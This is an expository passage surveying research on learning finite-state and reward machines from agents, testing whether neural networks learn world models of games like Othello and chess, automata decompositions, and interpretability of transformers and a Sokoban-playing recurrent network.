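Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes*, make the machine's transitions random. In their example, the coffee is bad 10% of the time and delivering bad coffee earns nothing, so the "coffee" event leads to one of two states. Their version of L* records how often each reward followed each history, and treats two rows as equal unless a statistical test of the kind used in Alergia finds that they differ. The agent has to produce each history many times, which makes membership queries even slower.

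### Learning the task from raw trajectories

The methods of Xu and Velasquez require someone to define events such as "coffee". *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) describes a method that requires neither event labels nor observed rewards. It requires the sequences of game states and the action probabilities of an agent that plays optimally.

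If two histories end in the same game state but the agent's action probabilities differ, the histories must have led to different states of the reward machine. Each such pair becomes a constraint, and a solver searches for a reward machine and an assignment of events to game states that together satisfy all the constraints.

Histories of length |S|u² are enough, where |S| is the number of game states and u is an upper limit on the number of reward machine states. The game, the true machine and a candidate machine running side by side have at most |S|u² joint states, so any longer history visits some joint state twice. Cutting out the loop between the two visits leaves a shorter history that ends in the same joint state, so longer histories can't add new constraints.

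For a 4 × 4 grid and a four-state machine, the formula gives a length of 256. In practice, length 9 was enough, but even that produced 414 million pairs. The active version starts with shorter histories and collects candidate machines that fit them. It then queries the pairs of longer histories on which the candidates are most evenly split, so each answer can rule out about half of them. On a task in which a robot patrols four rooms in order, the costs were:

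| | All histories | Active version |
|---|---|---|
| Longest history | 9 | 13 |
| Pairs stored | 414 million | 0.292 million |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Average total time | 7,186 s | 3,545 s |

Memory use fell by a factor of almost 170, but running time fell only by half, because the active version spent about 2,350 seconds on the initial problem with short histories. With its larger sample of candidates, the active version found the right machine in 96.6% of 30 trials by length 13. Shehab and colleagues describe the work as a foundation to build on. It assumes exact action probabilities after every queried history, and it recovers the machine's states and transitions but not the reward values, which require other methods.

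### Testing whether a model has learned the rules

A neural network trained on records of games might learn the rules without anyone extracting them. Vafa and colleagues test this for networks that predict the next move. They count a continuation as accepted if the network gives every move in it a probability above 1%, and they compare the network with the true DFA in two ways:

- The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state. It samples 30 continuations that the network accepts after one sequence and checks whether it also accepts them after the other. A single disagreement means that the pair fails.
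- The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true distinguishing suffixes that the network also treats as distinguishing. Precision is the share of the network's distinguishing suffixes that are correct.

The researchers trained networks on directions for routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Some learned from shortest paths, some from shortest paths under varying traffic, and some from random walks. They also tested two existing networks for the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on artificial games.

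| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, artificial games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three Manhattan networks scored very well on the usual measures. Almost 100% of their top predictions were legal turns, and a simple classifier could identify the current intersection from their internal values at least 91% of the time.

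The networks with low scores also failed more often when some of their moves were changed. Replacing 10% of the chosen turns with random legal ones cut the share of valid routes from 99% to 8% for the shortest-path network, while the random-walk network stayed near 100%. In Othello, the same change left 5% of the championship network's games fully legal, compared with 97% for the other network.

The compression test is strict, however. A network can score only 0.50 when about 2.3% of the sampled continuations cause a disagreement, because 0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.5, so the random-walk network may be better than its score suggests. Strictness doesn't account for the championship Othello network's score, which rounds to zero only if at least 16% of the continuations disagree on average.

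### Why legal moves are weak evidence

A network that perfectly predicts the legal moves after every legal sequence has recovered the DFA, but one that predicts them almost perfectly can be far from recovering it. In the simplified Connect-4 described earlier, a model that gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7 ignores the board completely, so its distinction recall is zero. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, its move is still legal in more than 99% of positions, because full columns are rare.

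Testing only the next move is like stopping L* at its first table for the two-key agent, where each column was a single observation. The random-walk network scored 100% on compression when Vafa and colleagues tested continuations of length one, but 50% on the full test.

Later work suggests that networks may learn this coarser structure. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes networks trained on Othello moves and then fine-tuned to output the board. The boards they output were often wrong, but had the same legal next moves as the true ones. Such a network has recovered enough of the board to choose a legal move, but not necessarily enough to predict which moves will be legal later.

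In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models' internal features matched the board with up to 99% accuracy. They see this as considerably stronger evidence that such models learn the board. But the Manhattan networks show that a network can encode its location and still treat equivalent routes differently, so results like these don't establish how a network will behave.

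Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that the probability cut-off in the compression and distinction tests is arbitrary. They instead look for a legal sequence of moves after which the network chooses an illegal one. Their program plays White against a chess network and picks the legal move that makes an illegal reply most likely. All 24 networks they trained made illegal moves. Against the 12 trained on random games, this attack succeeded in at least 97% of games.

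They also tested the networks against a program that picked White's moves at random. The network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 67% of its games against this program, compared with only 11% for one trained on 16 million human games. This seems to conflict with the Manhattan and Othello results, where random or artificial data worked better. But the human data set was larger, and a network trained on good players' games may beat a random opponent quickly, which leaves fewer chances for an illegal move.

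### What a policy can reveal about the rules

When the two-key agent walks past a door while holding one key, the rules may forbid opening the door, allow but penalize it, or allow it when waiting for a second key earns more reward. All three games could produce the same policy, and querying the agent could not distinguish them. Balogh and Jelasity point out the same problem in training on strong chess games, where illegal moves and bad moves are both absent.

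They tried to prevent illegal moves by training networks on the full set of legal moves in each position. Against random opponents, however, these networks made illegal moves in more games. This may be because a network trained to rate all legal moves equally gives none of them a clearly higher score, so a small error can give an illegal move the highest score.

Good play also leaves much of the game unexplored. Velasquez and colleagues recorded 10,000 runs of an optimal policy in the office with the unreliable coffee machine and built a reward machine from them. The reward machine showed that delivering coffee sometimes earns nothing, which a person might not have expected. It had no transitions for decorations, because the agent never stepped on one. Agents that are still learning can miss rewards too. Gaon and Brafman found that once an agent had discovered one reward, it tended to repeat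 the same route and had trouble finding others.

If an optimal agent acts differently in the same visible situation, the task must depend on something that happened earlier. Shehab and colleagues rely on this, but they define optimal play so that only one policy qualifies. Real agents, however, can have habits that serve no purpose. The Pong agent that picked its loop according to tiny differences between odd and even rounds would seem to be playing a game with two kinds of round. Different rewards can also lead to the same policy, so even a perfect agent may not identify a single reward machine. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) notes that a recent method for inferring reward machines from expert behaviour is not guaranteed to find the right one.

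Someone who wants the rules therefore has to query the game itself and try moves that a good player would avoid. Velasquez and colleagues suggest designing policies that visit the parts of the game the experimenter wants to understand.

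## Sub-automata and the layers of a network

L* returns a flat list of states, but many machines are combinations of smaller ones, called sub-automata. A neural network also consists of parts, usually layers that each pass their results to the next. If the layers of a trained agent matched the sub-automata of its machine, researchers could study and check the parts one at a time. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s how finite-state machines break into parts. Only experiments can show whether trained networks use the same parts, and most of the evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks.

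### Products and cascades

In a product, machines run side by side on the same input and ignore each other. For a robot on a rectangular grid, one machine can track the row and another the column. In a cascade, the machines have a fixed order, and each reads the input together with the states of the machines before it. If two machines in a cascade have transition functions δ and δ′, an input w changes their joint state as follows:

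(q, q′) → (δ(q, w), δ′(q′, (q, w)))

The two-key agent can be written as a cascade of two machines with two states each. The first stores a, which is 1 if the last key or door the agent saw was a key, and 0 otherwise. The second stores a bit b, which changes according to this table:

| Observation | a before the observation | Effect on b |
|---|---|---|
| k | 0 | none |
| k | 1 | set to 1 |
| d | 0 | none |
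| d | 1 | flip |
| n | 0 or 1 | none |

Both a and b start at 0, and the agent always holds a + b keys. After kk, both are 1. A door then sets a to 0 and flips b to 0, so no keys are left. After a single key, a is 1 and b is 0. A door then sets a to 0 and flips b to 1, so the agent still holds one key.

### The Krohn–Rhodes theorem

In 1965, Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that cascades of two kinds of basic component can reproduce every finite-state machine. One kind is the flip-flop, a one-bit memory that an input can set, reset or leave alone. The other is a machine based on a simple group. Its inputs only rearrange the states, so every step is reversible, and it can't be broken into smaller machines of the same kind. An example is a counter that starts again after a prime number of steps. The smallest such counter is a toggle, which switches between two states.

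In the cascade above, a is a flip-flop, but b is a mixture, since some inputs set it and others flip it. It splits into a toggle p and a flip-flop r, where b is 1 whenever p and r differ. Each "flip" switches p, and each "set to 1" sets r to the opposite of p. The three components a, p and r have eight joint states, although the agent needs only three states.

A cascade for this agent must include the toggle. A key followed by a door takes the agent from no keys to one key, and from one key to none, so repeating the pair keeps switching the agent between these two states. *Automata Cascades* (2022) explains that cascades made only of flip-flops capture exactly the "group-free" machines, which never cycle in this way.

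A machine can have many decompositions. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) states a version of the theorem in which every input to a component either rearranges its states or sends them all to the same one. This version guarantees a cascade of at most 2ⁿ components for a machine with n states. The limit for the two-key agent is eight, although two are enough. If components can read each other in both directions, flip-flops are enough for every machine. For example, two flip-flops form a toggle if both start at 0 and each takes the opposite of the other's value. The agent's behaviour therefore doesn't determine which sub-automata a network uses to produce it.

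### Recurrent networks built as cascades

The parts of a recurrent neural cascade, a type of recurrent network, provably correspond to small machines. Each neuron in a cascade receives the input, its own previous value and the values of the neurons before it. In *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades*, Knorozova and Ronca (2023) proved that cascades with sign or tanh activation can recognise all group-free regular languages, and no other regular languages, if every neuron gives a positive weight to its own previous value.

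The later paper *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (Knorozova and Ronca, 2024) covers languages with an input that never affects the output, such as "nothing" for the two-key agent. Knorozova and Ronca showed that, for these languages, each neuron in such a network is equivalent to a three-state machine.

Since the two-key agent needs a toggle, a cascade with positive weights can't reproduce it on sequences of every length. Negative weights help because they let a neuron change sign from one step to the next. But in an ordinary recurrent layer, every neuron can receive input from every other, so these theorems don't establish what individual neurons in a typical recurrent policy do.

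### Shortcuts in transformers

A transformer has no memory vector to update. Each of its layers has an attention step, which combines information from earlier positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position separately. The obvious way to simulate a machine uses one layer per input symbol, which is far more layers than real transformers have. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that fewer layers are enough.

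The general method treats each symbol as a function that takes every state to its next state. Applying two of these functions in a row gives another function. For the two-key agent, "key, then door" takes 0 keys to 1, 1 to 0 and 2 to 0. The first round combines neighbouring symbols, the second combines neighbouring pairs, and so on, so a sequence of 100 symbols takes seven rounds. The depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, and the method works for every finite-state machine.

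For many machines, the depth doesn't have to grow with the sequence length. A single layer can simulate a flip-flop by looking up the last input that set or reset it, or a modular counter by adding up the inputs and taking the remainder. If a machine is a cascade of such parts, a transformer can simulate them one after another. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar construction with a separate block of layers for each component, so layers in these proofs correspond to sub-automata.

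The constant-depth method has two limits. The width of the layers in the proof grows at least exponentially with the number of states. The method also fails for machines whose groups can't be built from modular counters. The smallest such group consists of the 60 even permutations of five objects (those that an even number of swaps can produce). Constant depth is impossible for these machines unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹, which theorists believe to be different, are the same.

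### A corridor in two layers

Some machines have even shorter shortcuts that don't follow the cascade. One example is a corridor with cells 0 to 3, where a step into a wall has no effect. The agent starts in cell 0 and makes the moves RRRRLR.

The first layer ignores the walls and counts each R as +1 and each L as −1. It attends evenly to the moves to get their average, from which the network can compute the running sum. The second layer finds the last contact with a wall, where the true cell is certain, and adds the change in the running sum since then.

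| Step | Move | Running sum | Last wall contact | Calculation | True cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 1 | start, cell 0, sum 0 | 0 + (1 − 0) | 1 |
| 2 | R | 2 | start, cell 0, sum 0 | 0 + (2 − 0) | 2 |
| 3 | R | 3 | step 3, cell 3, sum 3 | 3 + (3 − 3) | 3 |
| 4 | R | 4 | step 4, cell 3, sum 4 | 3 + (4 − 4) | 3 |
| 5 | L | 3 | step 4, cell 3, sum 4 | 3 + (3 − 4) | 2 |
| 6 | R | 4 | step 6, cell 3, sum 4 | 3 + (4 − 4) | 3 |

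The network can detect wall contacts from the sums alone. The corridor is three steps long, so the agent must be at the right-hand wall if the sum has just risen by three from an earlier low point, and at the left-hand wall if the sum has just fallen by three from an earlier high point.

Over 100 moves, the running sum in the first layer can take any of 201 values, from −100 to 100, but the corridor has only four cells, so this layer is not a smaller part of the corridor machine. A recurrent network could store just the current cell instead. L* would return the same four-state machine for both networks.

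### What training found

These proofs show that a transformer can represent the shortcuts, but not that training will find them. Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines. Each network had to give the machine's state after every symbol in random sequences of length 100. For every machine, at least one network got more than 99% of the states right. The table shows some of the results, from 20 training runs each:

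| Machine | States | Layers | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with 4 cells | 4 | 1 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Corridor with 9 cells | 9 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Toggle (parity) | 2 | 2 | 99.8% | 83.0% |
| Even permutations of 4 objects | 12 | 10 | 99.1% | 74.1% |
| All permutations of 5 objects | 120 | 13 | 99.3% | 91.2% |

Networks generally needed more layers for machines with more complicated groups, as the theory suggests, but there were exceptions. They needed ten layers to reach 99% on the even permutations of four objects, but at most seven on those of five objects, a larger group with no known constant-depth shortcut. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger machine's states give the network more information to learn from.

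In a four-layer network trained on a corridor, the first layer spread its attention evenly, as the running sum requires. Parts of the last layer focused on recent wall contacts and gave no attention to anything before them. Liu and colleagues describe this analysis as preliminary and don't claim that the networks use exactly the methods in their proofs.

The shortcuts failed when the test sequences differed from the training sequences. The parity networks had trained on sequences with about equal numbers of 0s and 1s. Their accuracy dropped when 1s were more or less common, and they made more mistakes on totals that were rare in training. This is consistent with the networks counting the 1s and then checking whether the total is odd or even. Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Transformers also did poorly when the training data showed only a few of the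 states. LSTM networks had none of these problems. A transformer that learned to write out each state before computing the next also stayed accurate on longer sequences and on unusual mixes of 0s and 1s.

If L* tested sequences with unusual totals, it would add states to reproduce these mistakes, as it did in the 26-state machine for an odd number of 1s described earlier.

### Testing whether trained layers follow the theory

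An attention pattern shows which positions a network reads from, but not what it does with the information. A small student-scale project tested the corridor networks further with causal scrubbing, which replaces a network's internal values with values from other inputs that a proposed explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the output should stay correct. Some networks seemed to use a method like the two-layer one above, but the internal structure varied greatly with the network's design and training settings.

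Lu, Schmidt and Zhao, in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, ran a stricter test on a two-layer transformer that adds 1 to a binary number. The theory predicts three operations for each output bit:

1. Copy the matching input bit.
2. Check whether all lower bits are 1, in which case there is a carry.
3. Output 1 if exactly one of the input bit and the carry is 1.

The researchers looked for a direction in the network's internal values that represents each quantity. They then replaced the value along that direction with the value from a different input, and checked whether the output changed as the three operations predict. Guessing would give a score of 0.5. The scores for 16-bit numbers were:

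| Place in the network | Input bit | Carry | Output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attention step | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| First feed-forward step | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Second attention step | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Second feed-forward step | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Each quantity scored highest in the predicted place. When the researchers replaced the third operation with a wrong one, the score for the output bit fell to between 0.52 and 0.54, and an untrained network scored about 0.50 throughout. These controls make it unlikely that the method simply finds whatever structure the researchers look for. The carry's score, oddly, falls to 0.69 and then rises to 0.92. Lu and colleagues say that the carry stays available in later layers, but this doesn't explain why its score falls and then recovers.

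In the same experiment, linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal values, read each quantity with at least 97% accuracy. But when the researchers used the probes' directions for the replacement test, the scores were only 0.68 to 0.82. A probe can therefore read a quantity accurately without finding the direction the network uses.

A flat machine describes this task very poorly. Any DFA that checks the addition of n-bit numbers needs on the order of 2ⁿ states, so 16-bit numbers already take tens of thousands, while the three operations fit in a few lines. Lu and colleagues also link the state count to the failure of recurrent networks. The best recurrent network of the transformer's size got 7% of the 16-bit sums right, and the best one twice that size got 10%. The link seems doubtful, because 16 bits of memory provide 65,536 states, and even the smaller LSTM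 had 223 memory units. Difficulty in training is a more likely cause.

### Layers of language models

Language models provide less tidy evidence. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) reports two methods in models trained to predict where objects end up after a series of rearrangements. One combines rearrangements in a hierarchy, much like the pairwise method above. The other first works out the parity, which is whether the series amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps. This rules out half of the possible arrangements, and the model then uses the hierarchical method to find the right one.

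Parity is a two-state sub-automaton of this task, because each rearrangement either flips it or leaves it unchanged. Two networks can therefore have the same minimal machine even if only one of them computes parity separately. A network could also track only a coarser machine, such as parity, and never the full state. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) investigates this possibility.

In a larger model, the layers don't seem to apply one change each. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) examines how models track the contents of boxes as a text describes changes to them. If each layer of CodeLlama-13B applied one change, probes should find a box's earlier contents most easily in earlier layers, but the probes showed no such order. The model seemed to process all the changes in parallel when it reached the question, which led to various errors.

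*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains why working step by step is hard for this kind of network. Each new state depends on the previous one, so the network has to compute it in a higher layer and eventually runs out of layers.

A recurrent network can reuse the same part at every step, which makes that part easier to find. In a task involving permutations of five objects in records of Python sessions, *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) traces state tracking to a single head, one of several parallel units in a layer. Accuracy dropped when the researchers rescaled this head, but not when they rescaled the others. The network could multiply parts of its memory by negative numbers, and the researchers class the version without this ability as unable to track states. This fits the theory, since a toggle that stores +1 or −1 has to multiply by −1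 to switch.

### Learning components separately

If the parts of a system are known, L* can learn them one at a time. Two independent machines with 10 and 12 states have 120 joint states, but L* has to learn only 22 states if it handles them separately. With three input symbols, the |Σ|n² estimate gives 43,200 membership queries for the whole system and 732 for the two parts.

A cascade saves less because the second machine also reads the state of the first. If the 12-state machine comes second, it has 3 × 10 = 30 possible inputs. The estimate is then 300 queries for the first machine and 4,320 for the second, together about a ninth of the estimate for the whole system.

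*Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration (Extended Version)* (Fujinami, Waga and colleagues, 2025) deals with systems that engineers build from components they can test but not look inside. The engineers know how the components connect and can query each one directly. Learning every component completely can waste effort, because a component may have functions that the system never uses. The paper's method uses the machines learned so far to work out which inputs each component can receive, and queries only those.

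One of their tests used a central component connected to three others, each with about ten states. In a second version, roughly half of each component was redundant. The table gives averages over ten random systems:

| Components | What L* learned | States | Queries | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added redundancy | whole system | 3,300 | 347,000 | 1 of 10 |
| No added redundancy | each component | 38.4 | 2,600 | 10 of 10 |
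| No added redundancy | only the parts in use | 38.4 | 2,100 | 10 of 10 |
| About half redundant | whole system | 3,200 | 238,000 | 1 of 10 |
| About half redundant | each component | 540 | 37,000 | 10 of 10 |
| About half redundant | only the parts in use | 37.4 | 2,300 | 10 of 10 |

Learning the whole system usually gave a wrong machine because the equivalence check used random sequences, which missed the remaining errors. The component methods also used random sequences, but they checked much smaller machines.

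The method that learns only the parts in use needs more computation between queries. With seven outer components instead of three, this took hundreds of seconds, compared with about five seconds for learning each component completely. The number of possible inputs to a component also grows exponentially with the number of connections into it, and the largest systems the method learned had only dozens of states.

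A neural network doesn't come with a list of components or a diagram of how they connect. Other methods need less information. Fujinami and colleagues describe one that starts with a separate component for every input symbol and merges components when a counterexample shows that their symbols affect each other. However, it assumes that each symbol goes to only one component, while any layer of a neural network may use any part of the input.

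### Querying a layer through a readout

L* could also be applied to a single layer. The experimenter would choose a readout, a function that turns the layer's internal values into one of a few symbols, such as a probe or a rule that assigns each vector to a cluster. A membership query would return the readout's value after a chosen history, instead of the agent's action, and L* would look for the smallest machine that predicts the readout. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (Park and Choi, 2026) similarly treats two inputs as equivalent if they give the same result for whatever the analyst chooses to observe, which may be inside the model.

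If a network implements the two-key agent with the cascade of a and b, a readout of a gives a two-state machine. A readout of b gives four states, because a determines how b changes. The machine for the agent's actions has only three, because it doesn't distinguish between the two ways of holding one key (a = 1 and b = 0, or a = 0 and b = 1). To isolate b's own two-state machine, the experimenter would have to set a inside the network and treat it as an input.

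A machine that predicts a readout isn't enough to show that the network contains a sub-automaton. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) warns that a probe can reconstruct information that the model never learned as a separate variable. A convincing case would need several kinds of evidence:

- The current state and the next input, together with the states of any earlier components, determine the next state. This should also hold for histories that the experimenter didn't use to build the readout.
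- Swapping the layer's internal values between two histories in the same state doesn't affect later behaviour. Swapping them between different states changes the behaviour as the machine predicts.
- An untrained network and a deliberately wrong machine both fail these tests.
- The machine is simpler than the one for the whole agent. Otherwise, the layer may just be carrying the agent's full state.

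When the swapping test changes a recurrent network's memory, the change carries over to the next step, so the experimenter can see whether the memory develops as the machine predicts. In a transformer, a layer's values affect only higher layers, not the same layer at the next step. The readout may therefore behave exactly like a finite-state machine even though the layer never updates a state.

Researchers have already tried parts of this approach. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* applies swaps to data from a random process whose hidden states the experimenters know. One test replaces a layer's values with the average for a given state. Another compares swaps between histories in the same recovered state with swaps between histories in different states. The second test stopped showing a difference when the hidden states were hard to infer from the observations. Lu and colleagues tested for operations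 they had specified beforehand. Both studies tested a proposed structure, whereas L* would have to discover one.

### Plans spread over a Sokoban board

Some of the most detailed work on the memory of a game-playing agent studies a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and doesn't use finite-state machines. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network represents its own actions about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, it sometimes walks in circles, which gives it more time to compute.

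Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how this planning happens. The network has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times for every move. Each layer's memory contains 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square of the board. The researchers identified 59 of the 96 channels as "path channels". A high number on a square in a "right" channel, for example, means the network plans to push a box to the right when the box reaches that square.

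The network builds a plan from both ends, using the same small set of weights on every square:

1. It marks first moves next to the boxes and last moves next to the targets.
2. It extends these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights encode how each move changes a position, so they form part of a model of the game's rules.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. Another path can then take over.
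4. If several directions compete on one square, the strongest suppresses the others.

Separate long-term channels store moves for later. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

To test their account, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps. This lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The researchers also changed channel values to make the agent take a different action, which worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels and 53.2% with the channels for the agent's own movement. Directions found by probes worked less often, at 82.5% and 20.7% respectively.

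The account is incomplete because 21 channels have no clear meaning. The detailed analysis also covers only one network, although the researchers found the same main mechanisms in four others.

If the board's squares are seen as small components that read their neighbours, they don't form a cascade, because they influence each other in both directions. The three layers don't divide the task into three separate machines either, because the path channels are spread across them.

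In principle, L* could describe the same agent as one flat machine, but every different picture of the board would be a separate input symbol. If a plan held just one of four directions or nothing for each square of a 10 × 10 board, there would be about 8 × 10⁶⁹ possible plans. The machine would need only those that affect later actions, but it would list them one by one, without showing that the same rule extends a path on every square.

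A flat machine also wouldn't show why the agent prefers short routes. In training, the agent received a small penalty for every step, but the path channels don't record the length of a plan. The agent usually chooses the shorter path because its two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. A flat machine would show which route the agent takes in each case, but not how to change its choice.

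The researchers also multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, which makes longer paths more stable. With this change, the network solved a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. A flat machine that was learned on the small boards couldn't read the larger one, because its alphabet would have no symbols for it.
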